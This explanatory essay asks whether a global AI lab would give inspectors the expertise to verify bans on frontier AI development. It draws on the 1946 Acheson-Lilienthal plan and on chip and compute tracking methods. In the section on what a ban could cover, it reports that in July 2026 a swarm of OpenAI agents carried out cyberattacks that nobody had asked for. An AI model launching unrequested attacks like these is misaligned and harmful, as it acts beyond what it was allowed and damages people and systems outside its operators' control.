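# Can a global AI lab supply the expertise needed to verify and enforce bans on dangerous AI systems?

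## What is a global AI lab, and what would a ban ask inspectors to check?

A global AI lab is a laboratory that several states would run together to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). So far it exists only in proposals. Several of these pair the lab with a ban on AI systems that states agree are too dangerous for companies or single governments to build. The states would then need a way to check whether everyone is complying. One argument for the lab is that it would keep the inspectors competent, a claim that American officials first made about atomic energy in 1946. The strength of that argument depends on what the inspectors would have to check, which in turn depends on what the ban covers.

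### Training, running and compute

An AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, an automated process repeatedly adjusts the weights using large amounts of data until the model performs well. Running the trained model, called inference, means using those fixed weights to compute an answer from an input. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* that training typically takes many times more computing power than running, so a developer who has trained one capable system can run many copies of it at once. Frontier development means building models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

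Compute is the computing power used for either activity. It comes from specialised chips, and because chips differ in strength, policy papers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Analysts measure training compute as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a run, where each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A FLOP threshold is a total above which stricter rules apply. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run can work out the total, even in advance, but the total does not show how dangerous the resulting model will be. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they do not know at what scale of training the most dangerous abilities would appear,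 and they set their proposed thresholds low for that reason.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to the agreed rules, for example by counting the chips in a data centre. Enforcement is what others do to stop, reverse or punish a violation once they have found it, such as cutting the data centre's owner off from new chips. Even an inspection system that works perfectly may not help against a government that leaves the agreement and openly starts a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues therefore plan separately for open defiance, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions and keeping more forceful disruption in reserve.

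### Four institutions behind two nicknames

People often call proposed international AI bodies a "CERN for AI" or an "IAEA for AI". CERN is a particle-physics laboratory that its member states fund together. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Both labels are used loosely, and together they cover at least four different institutions.

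A lab with a monopoly would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A joint lab beside private ones would pool governments' money and chips while companies kept developing their own models, and it could exist without any ban. Both are global labs because both would develop frontier AI. A safety-research centre would study how to make AI systems reliable or how to test them, and could do much of this on models built by others. A verification-only lab is a narrower kind of safety-research centre. It would invent and test ways to check compliance, such as tamper-resistant devices that monitor chips, but would train no frontier models. An inspectorate would visit sites, examine records and report what it found, but would not develop the restricted technology.

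A monopoly lab needs an inspectorate to check that nobody else is building the banned systems. It is disputed whether an inspectorate also needs a lab.

### Three designs

Of the proposed designs, the 2023 Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium (MAGIC) would give a global lab the most complete monopoly. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks.) Only MAGIC would be allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would impose a moratorium on all other advanced development worldwide. Narrow systems, which do one kind of job, would remain unrestricted. The consortium would be exclusive and highly secure, and its members would support it collectively and share the benefits equitably. The plan depends on the moratorium, which is its least developed part. It has no specific rules for enforcing a ban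 on large training runs, little detail on who would detect violations, and no assessment of whether states would accept a ban.

In a proposal for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Cass-Beggs and colleagues call for a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves hard commitments to later protocols. An early protocol, on public safety, would sort AI systems into four tiers.

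| Tier | Assessed risk to global public safety | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | No internationally coordinated limits; governments regulate as they please |
| 2 | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common global standards |
| 3 | Tolerable | Only an international joint lab may develop and run the system |
| 4 | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist |

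Five bodies could carry this out. A council would make the key political decisions, and a commission would give scientific advice. An agency would set standards and monitor whether states apply them, a separate lab would conduct joint AI research, and an adjudication mechanism would settle disputes. The lab's monopoly would cover only tier three, which puts the design somewhere between a world monopoly and a joint lab among competitors. The stated purpose of that monopoly is to end the race that tempts companies or countries to cut corners on safety. Supplying the agency with expertise is a separate reason one could want the lab.

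Someone also has to assign systems to these tiers. The scheme covers proposed systems as well as existing ones, so an official may have to place a model in a tier before anyone has trained it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare this decision with nuclear safety, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to stay below one in 10,000 per year. AI has no comparable figure, and according to Scher and colleagues, the field lacks reliable methods even for predicting when dangerous capabilities will emerge.

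Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It is based on the view that nobody should build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers have worked out how to control it, which could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, respectively.

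Any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and perhaps half that in practice. At the practical rate, an unmonitored cluster of 16 could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

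The MIRI draft also restricts research and gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips. It does not set up a frontier lab, and lists a "globally-monitored AI development project" only among the possible conditions for lifting the halt, along with a years-long record of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend). Until the halt was lifted, no one would lawfully do frontier development anywhere, and inspectors would be policing work that only violators still did. This makes the MIRI draft the hardest case for anyone who thinks inspectors can manage without a lab.

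### What a ban could cover

Across the designs, a ban might restrict four things: chips and the data centres that hold them, training runs, finished models, and research.

Chips are the most tangible thing to check. They are expensive and specialised, frontier training needs thousands of them, and few companies can make them. Inspectors would have to establish where the chips are and whether any have gone missing. This is easier at declared sites, which their owners report and open to inspection, than at covert ones. For covert sites, Scher and colleagues rely on supply-chain records, monitoring of power consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. Even if new production soon far exceeded the old stock, the danger would come from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their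 share of the world total.

Even when inspectors know where a chip is, they must still check what it is being used for. At a declared site, they must first determine whether the machines are training a new model or running an existing one, and then whether any training run stays under the threshold. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would also confirm that the medium-sized runs that need approval used only approved methods, perhaps from a fixed list, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

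Under the CIGI tiers, the legality of a finished model depends on how risky it is, so somebody has to find out what it can do. That takes elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model is capable of by prompting, tools or further training. A model is also a file that a thief can copy, so Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest making good cybersecurity a condition of a tier-two licence. Scher and colleagues mostly try to avoid the need to inspect finished models. Their draft stops dangerous models before anyone trains them, but they warn that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already existed, governments would also have to control the running of models, by more invasive means. This approach had become less workable a year later. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei (2026),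 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, judged the economic damage minimal but feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

Research is the least tangible thing to restrict and the most controversial. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for them. First, better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, since 3⁴ is 81, so the capability now reached at the upper threshold would be reachable at the lower one. Second, progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the network architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own, close to two years of ordinary progress, and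 a similar jump might arrive with little warning. Third, researchers might find a way of building AI that hardly depends on large amounts of compute, and chip inspectors would then be watching the wrong thing. To check a research ban, states would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think the task is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

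A ban could cover any one of these objects without the others, but the MIRI draft covers more than one because limits on training runs mean little if nobody knows where the chips are, and better algorithms make both controls less effective. The objects also differ in the expertise needed to inspect them. An inspector can count chips without knowing much about machine learning, but judging whether a research project is leading towards a forbidden capability seems, at least at first sight, to require someone who could have run the project.

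### Where politics stood in December 2026

No binding ban on frontier AI development existed in December 2026, but the idea of a slowdown had gained support inside leading AI companies. More than 1,200 of their employees had signed a petition urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. In January he had argued that one was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would press on if democracies held back, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026). He changed his mind because of the July attack and the speed at which AI was beginning to build its own successors.

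Amodei asks for a slower rate of improvement and explicitly not for a halt to training. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, citing the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated the plan in November, called for keeping export controls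 on China, and described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The plan differs greatly from what MIRI wants, but it also depends on someone being able to check compliance.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It creates no legally binding rules, as *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes (Kanchwala, 2026). The industry is also divided. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

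The most ambitious official request came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would have to include "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office for most of that year (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

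## Why would an enforcer need to develop what it polices?

The claim that inspectors must build what they police comes from *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which an American government committee and its consultants completed in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute most of the text to the consultants, headed by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project. The foreword to the official edition, the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), presents the plan as a basis for public discussion, not as policy.

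The consultants first considered a system of inspection, in which states would promise not to make bombs, remain free to mine uranium and run reactors, and let inspectors in. But work towards a power station and work towards a bomb are nearly identical for much of the way. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates out the kind of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people of every rank as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. The consultants concluded unanimously that inspection alone offered no prospect of security. Their reasons were "not merely technical, but primarily the inseparable political, social, and organizational problems". Countries would keep competing in atomic energy and suspect each other of cheating, and that suspicion would give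 them a motive to cheat.

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium (a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material), do all the mining and refining, and run every plant that could make bomb material. States and companies could do less dangerous work under licence, such as running small research reactors. They gave two reasons for handing development to the body responsible for security, only one of which concerns expertise.

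### What a police force would miss

The consultants wrote that an agency with purely repressive duties would very soon "not know enough to be able to recognize new elements of danger" or new ways around the rules. Their example was the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated uranium-235, the bomb material, from ordinary uranium. In 1946 these plants were so large and used so much power that an inspector could hardly overlook one. The consultants thought such plants would probably always be this conspicuous, but said this was "not a law of nature". If somebody found a compact method, an inspector looking for another Oak Ridge might miss it, because nobody can search intelligently for something "of whose principle of design and operation one has never heard". The controlling agency therefore had to be at least as inventive and well informed as anyone trying to evade it.

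A ban also needs someone to decide where dangerous work begins. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve any of three problems: obtaining raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making weapons from it. By this test uranium mining was dangerous, while a small research reactor could be safe. They warned that the line between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed" and that an agency unqualified to redraw it would not deserve confidence. They said the Authority should be the first to know if a new material could be used in bombs, so it had to remain the "best informed agency".

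Even experts could misjudge which activities were safe. The consultants classed large power reactors as safe if they ran on denatured fuel, meaning uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope (a variant of the same element) so that it would still produce power but not readily explode. They acknowledged that a determined state could remove the added isotope, and guessed that it might need two or three years to make a few weapons from one reactor's fuel. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a highly speculative idea that history has not borne out. Other scientists criticised it soon after publication, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project. A follow-up statement explained that secrecy about the technical facts had misled the public about how much safety denaturing gave. People with first-hand knowledge of the bomb had relied on a weak safeguard, and some of their critics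 knew the field just as well. The episode is good evidence that a control agency needs informed critics, but weaker evidence that it should be the only body doing the work it polices.

The consultants also doubted that good scientists would become police. Searching for bad faith would give inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They thought such a job might draw the kind of man who had joined the prohibition squads, which enforced America's ban on alcohol. They compared an agency that developed atomic energy to the young airlines, where people could join a growing industry early. They offered no evidence beyond these comparisons, and their conclusion was cautious. They said it was not "an unreasonable hope" that the Authority would attract able people, and that its chances were far better than a police body's.

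Once hired, these people would do much of their inspecting in the course of other work. A national laboratory that wanted a research reactor would submit its design for approval and advice, and the Authority would send staff "in the dual role of research workers and inspectors". Its engineers would often visit licensed power stations, mainly to help the operators. The consultants expected the Authority to learn far more this way than from direct inspection, partly because its staff would know more than their hosts and could help them. That seems right for laboratories that want help, but one that is hiding something will not invite the Authority's staff in. For suspected secret sites, the consultants relied instead on a legal procedure, in which the Authority would present its evidence to a body such as the International Court and ask for access. Running its own plants would also let the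 Authority choose processes and layouts that were easy to audit, and avoid mining ore deposits that were not.

The Authority was also to conduct research on atomic explosives, which the consultants classed as a dangerous activity closed to everyone else. They accepted that the research might have peaceful by-products, but its main purpose was to find out what such weapons could become. They thought that ignorance on this point was itself dangerous, and that a ban on further study would be hard to enforce and would prolong the ignorance. They allowed that the charter might postpone explosives research until a late stage. Once it began, the Authority would have been the only lawful atomic weapons laboratory in the world. That is the closest counterpart in 1946 to a global lab that trains frontier models while everyone else is forbidden to.

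### The argument from monopoly

The other argument is that a monopoly leaves an inspector with less to prove. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine must work out where the ore is going and what for. If only the Authority may mine, finding anyone else's mine is enough to prove a violation. The consultants wrote in their chapter on the Authority's functions that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". They called such a mine a "red light", and said the same of reactors.

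This argument depends on exclusive rights and on having few things to look for. Atomic energy left unusually few, because uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction and rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions. The consultants hoped that controlling raw materials would make large-scale inspection of anything else unnecessary. The argument does not require an enforcer with experience at the technological frontier, since a geologist can recognise an illegal mine without having designed a reactor.

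A clear signal of violation does not strictly require a lab. The signal is clear when nobody outside the Authority may do the work, but it would be just as clear if the work were banned for everyone. Under the MIRI draft, a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP is a violation whoever conducts it and whatever the model is for. The 1946 plan had a lawful operator because the consultants wanted the benefits of atomic energy. "Safe" power reactors would run on material that only "dangerous" plants could make, and the consultants estimated that each kilowatt from the safe reactors would require about another kilowatt from the dangerous plants. Banning the dangerous plants would have ended atomic power altogether.

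The monopoly argument also makes the expertise argument somewhat less important, because the better a simple prohibition works, the less an inspector has to judge. In a chapter on scientific knowledge, the consultants themselves judged that scientists already knew enough in 1946 to design controls that would last for the reasonably foreseeable future. The field was changing fast, but it had "firm anchor points", above all the need for uranium. On this view, the enforcer needs expertise mainly to notice if one of these points starts to become less reliable.

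They did get one forecast wrong. They thought nobody would reproduce the Sun's fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future, but in November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need a fission bomb to set them off. AI has no single ingredient that is as sure to stay essential. Chips come closest, but better algorithms keep reducing the number needed.

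### Where the expertise argument can fail

Without the monopoly argument, the case for an enforcer that develops the technology comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology keeps changing, so new dangers and new methods of evasion will appear.
2. An enforcer can recognise them only if it knows about as much as the people who might use them.
3. Knowledge that current comes only from developing the technology. (Disputable.)
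4. People with that knowledge will work for an enforcer only if the job includes development. (Disputable.)
5. Therefore the enforcer must develop the technology itself.

The first premise was plainly true of atomic energy in 1946 and is true of AI now. The second is reasonable wherever inspectors have to interpret what they see, but it overstates the expertise needed just to find an undeclared mine or rack of chips.

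For the third, the consultants could point to the American lead in atomic weapons, which their chapter on the transition to international control attributes partly to "experience and know-how obtainable only in the actual practice of making atomic weapons". Skill that nobody can fully write down is now usually called tacit knowledge. But recognising something may take less of it than making it. The same chapter distinguishes know-how from theory, which one person can pass to another by word of mouth, in a formula or in a note. The consultants thought the UN negotiators would need further secret information to weigh alternative plans and notice if anyone was withholding something relevant, but that this information involved "almost nothing of know-how". Inspectors would need more, since the consultants wanted them to be as well informed about a plant as its operators. Still, the consultants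 had conceded that a person can understand quite a lot about the danger without having built anything.

They also did not expect the Authority to learn everything by doing the work itself. It would keep in touch with laboratories around the world, and some of its inspectors would merely have access to their colleagues' research. An agency with no lab of its own might be able to get the same access by other means, though whether it could in practice may depend on the inspection task.

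The fourth premise depends on what other jobs are available. The consultants compared an agency that builds things with one that only polices. They did not consider an employer that pays well, gives its staff hard research problems in detection, or borrows people from industry for a year or two. If any such employer can hire and keep competent people, the premise is false.

A monopoly on dangerous research would also help the Authority recruit, because physicists who wanted to do that research could not do it anywhere else. A global AI lab operating beside private companies would have to compete for staff, and the chance to work at the frontier might not be enough to attract them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) raises the possibility that the best American researchers would be reluctant to join a government project, and lists easier recruitment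 as one reason for the US government to prefer an international one.

Even if all four premises hold, they do not show how much development the enforcer must do. The second premise requires it to keep up with potential violators, who might be close behind the leading companies or several years behind. If they are several years behind, a much smaller lab could keep up with them.

### If nobody may lawfully go further

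The consultants considered banning atomic energy in every form and enforcing the ban with "an army of inspectors roaming the earth". They thought this would exhaust everyone and make nobody safer, because governments cannot stop people from being curious. But they conceded that if atomic energy had no conceivable use except mass destruction, the incentive to prohibit it completely "might be very great". So they preferred development partly because of the benefits they expected from it.

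Scher and colleagues think superintelligence is much closer to that exceptional case, at least for now. Developers cannot give a model a particular goal by adjusting its weights by hand, and they cannot say with certainty why it made a particular choice or how it would behave in unfamiliar situations. If Scher and colleagues are right, no one could yet collect the benefits of superintelligence safely. The same facts make experience in building models less valuable to an inspector. An engineer who runs a reactor learns a good deal about what reactors do, but someone who has trained a frontier model may still be unable to tell what the next one will do.

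A total ban weakens the first premise. Lawful work above the threshold would stop producing new methods, so inspectors who knew the field when the halt began would stay current with lawful work. Only a violator making discoveries in secret could get ahead of them, probably with far fewer people and chips than the industry once had. But the consultants feared exactly such secret discoveries, and the lack of lawful research at the frontier might leave everyone outside the secret project unaware of what had become possible. For explosives, they proposed continuing the research in one place. The equivalent for AI would be a lab exempt from the ban, which would itself discover new methods that inspectors would then have to look for elsewhere.

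Skills would also fade during a halt that could last decades, as the people who had trained frontier models retired. The MIRI draft would preserve some practice by letting developers conduct approved medium-sized runs, but it is unclear how well that would prepare anyone to recognise a run a hundred times larger that used an unfamiliar algorithm. Recruitment would probably become harder too, because inspectors under a total ban would spend their careers policing a closed field, nearly the same job that the consultants compared to that of the prohibition squads. A total ban therefore weakens the argument from new dangers but somewhat strengthens the argument from staffing.

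### The Baruch Plan

Nobody ever tried the 1946 proposal. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present it, and Baruch changed it considerably. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Baruch Plan of June 1946 left mining and refining to private industry and gave the Authority direct control only of activities "potentially dangerous to world security". The Authority would only license or inspect the rest. This removed much of the everyday work through which it was supposed to learn who was doing what with uranium. Baruch also wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters, threatened violators with swift punishment, and demanded a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, before the United States had given up anything comparable.

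The Soviet Union replied within days with its own plan. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each state would set the penalties for violations in its own laws. In the final vote on Baruch's plan in December, ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined". Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed to foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Many American policymakers saw their own bombs as necessary for defence and useful in diplomacy. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a mortal threat to Moscow. The plan failed for reasons other than the competence of the proposed inspectors, so its failure is not evidence against the expertise argument.

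The United States had the most experienced bomb-makers in the world, yet the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, surprised most of its intelligence and military planners. Groves had believed that the Soviet Union could not quickly exploit its low-grade uranium without "a revolution in extraction techniques". The Americans had no right to inspect anything in the Soviet Union, so the case shows only that experience did not make up for a lack of access, not whether inspectors with access would have needed that experience.

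### What the AI proposals claim

Recent AI proposals borrow much from 1946, but the expertise argument is hard to find among their reasons for a lab. A more common reason is to end the race. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give this as the purpose of their lab's monopoly. It is also central to Forethought's plan for a coalition of mostly democratic countries, whose members would ban frontier training outside a joint project. On this view, most of the gains come from the monopoly and from preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. A monopoly would let the project slow down at critical moments, when a pause of even a few months could be very valuable.

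The project would contract out development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An international body that buys its models does not automatically learn how to make them. Unless the contract included its inspectors in the development work, the body could have a monopoly on frontier AI and still lack the knowledge that the 1946 consultants considered essential.

Other proposals justify a lab by what it would produce. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a campaign inspired by the Baruch Plan, wants a public-private lab costing more than $15 billion, chiefly to give states a reason to join. Members would obtain "vast economic and political benefits", including advanced industrial AI and more bargaining power. The lab would be one of three agencies in an organisation meant to build safe AIs and "reliably ban unsafe ones". *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch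 Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) also appeals to the Baruch Plan, as a way to manage risk and share benefits, but does not mention a lab. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* bases its case on Europe's economic performance, its security and the need for trustworthy AI. The lab Brundage describes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* would develop AI for "global and civilian uses".

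Some authors assign verification to a separate body. In a project summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes two institutions that would reinforce each other. An International AI Agency would monitor and verify, and only countries that accepted verifiable rules on safe computing could import large numbers of chips. A "CERN for AI" would centralise frontier training. An article in Lawfare also argues that finding unauthorised AGI projects would require a verification process, and suggests the IAEA as the model. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for dropping the lab altogether, because the politically realistic version, a new lab trying to catch up with the leaders, would do little for safety. It recommends that governments first agree on a treaty with red lines and then create a verification body.

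*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) comes closest to the consultants' arrangement. It would place a "Designated Verification Project" inside the organisation that builds AGI, with staff developing technology to check compliance with possible international limits on AI. The organisation looks more like one side's lab than a shared one, since another of its divisions would track adversaries' progress. The verification staff would work near model-builders, as the 1946 consultants wanted for their inspectors, but they would make tools for inspectors to use. Under the plan, they would explore methods built into hardware, which a verification-only lab could also do.

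## Can inspectors track AI computing without building frontier models?

Inspectors can do most of this work without building frontier models. They need people who can read shipping records, satellite images and electricity data to find chips, and experts in computer security and chip engineering to check what a known data centre is doing. Experience of training large models matters in a few cases, mainly when inspectors must judge whether an operator's account of a training run is believable. The need for expertise justifies a global lab only if those cases are important and hard to cover in any other way.

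### How long a hidden run would take

Inspectors have to work faster than a violator can finish a forbidden run. The time a run needs is:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real job achieves. Sixteen H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second at 40% utilisation. They would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the MIRI draft starts to require approval, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, where its ban begins.

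Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times of 7.3 days and two years. They assume 50% utilisation and a violator who uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers on which the 10¹⁵ figure is based. Their arithmetic is correct under those assumptions, and an inspector would be wise to plan with the shorter times.

The draft also bans further training of 10²³ FLOP or more on models that existed before the agreement, many of which anyone can download. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would reach that threshold in 73 days. Clusters of this size are allowed outside monitored facilities, so the limit on unmonitored cluster size is a much weaker safeguard against retraining old models than against training new ones.

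Larger clusters leave far less time. The table lists estimates by Scher and colleagues and the date by which they want every cluster of each size registered.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
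| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could first complete a forbidden run, so the search has almost no room for delay.

### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the specialised memory AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors at these plants could record each chip and track it to its data centre. Auditors, customs officers and semiconductor engineers could do this work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect such tracking to keep working even if dangerous projects come to need far fewer chips, and in the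 worst case governments could halt production altogether.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government that could demand sales records should do much better. But about 3.4 million chips belonged to small companies and unknown owners outside China, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A thousand H100s would be enough to complete a forbidden training run in 12 days.

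Satellites can reliably pick out data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That is enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, since one H100 draws 700 watts and the cooling needs power too. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other big buildings. Power lines can also help identify one, because a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city. Aluminium smelters use a lot of electricity too, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every one to make sure that nobody has secretly converted it into a data centre. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only about a megawatt, so satellites may well miss it.

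Once a building is under suspicion, a visit can settle whether it is a data center, since racks of servers and their cooling are obvious from inside. Inspectors could also check a building's design during construction to rule out hidden rooms, as the IAEA does. Checking a chip's location remotely is less dependable. Scher and colleagues considered updating chips' firmware, the basic software that controls them, so that they report their location. But the chips in use in 2025 had no such feature, owners could refuse the update, and a government could probably defeat the feature. For now, inspectors would have to visit random samples of chips and compare their serial numbers with the register.

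The other way to find a covert site is through the people who work there. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. With so many people involved in a project, any one of them might reveal it. To protect whistleblowers, they suggest that all relevant staff regularly visit an office the inspectors control, so that an employer cannot tell who reported something. National intelligence agencies would also look for leaks, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies. Finding sites this way gets harder as AI takes over more of the work and a secret project needs fewer people.

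Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need 1,000 in about two years, making it too small for satellites to find reliably. Skill at training models would not make the building that houses the chips easier to see, though it might help inspectors estimate how small a cluster to look for.

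### Six ways to check a declared site

Once inspectors know where the chips are, Baker and colleagues want them to check whether the declared jobs ran as described, whether those jobs comply with the rules, and whether the site is also doing anything it has not declared. A violator will choose whichever check is easiest to beat, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest part. Even when a model is described honestly, its compliance can depend on what it is able to do, which chip inspections will not reveal.

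Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle provide all the verification needed, including for covert sites, and using several would give inspectors a backup if one fails.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Skills it needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of what it runs | Owners or manufacturers may tamper with it | Chip security, cryptography |
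| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Network engineering, security |
| Physical sensors with re-execution | Meters record power use, and trusted machines rerun parts of the declared work | The measurements are imprecise | Electronics, statistics, some knowledge of training |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Loyal staff may stay silent | Investigation, witness protection |
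| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | Staff may lie well | Interviewing, some knowledge of the work |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the operator's help | Other states cannot easily check it | Espionage and analysis |

Records made by the chip itself would give inspectors the clearest view of what it was used for. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could log every job and sign the log so that any alteration would be detectable. Such protections have a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel listed 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant features. Under a treaty between rival powers, the chip's designer might even be helping the violator.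 If existing chips proved impossible to secure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid this problem because inspectors can have them built separately, from simple designs that both sides have examined. Inspectors can also add them to chips already in use. But inspectors then see the chip only from outside and must infer what it is doing.

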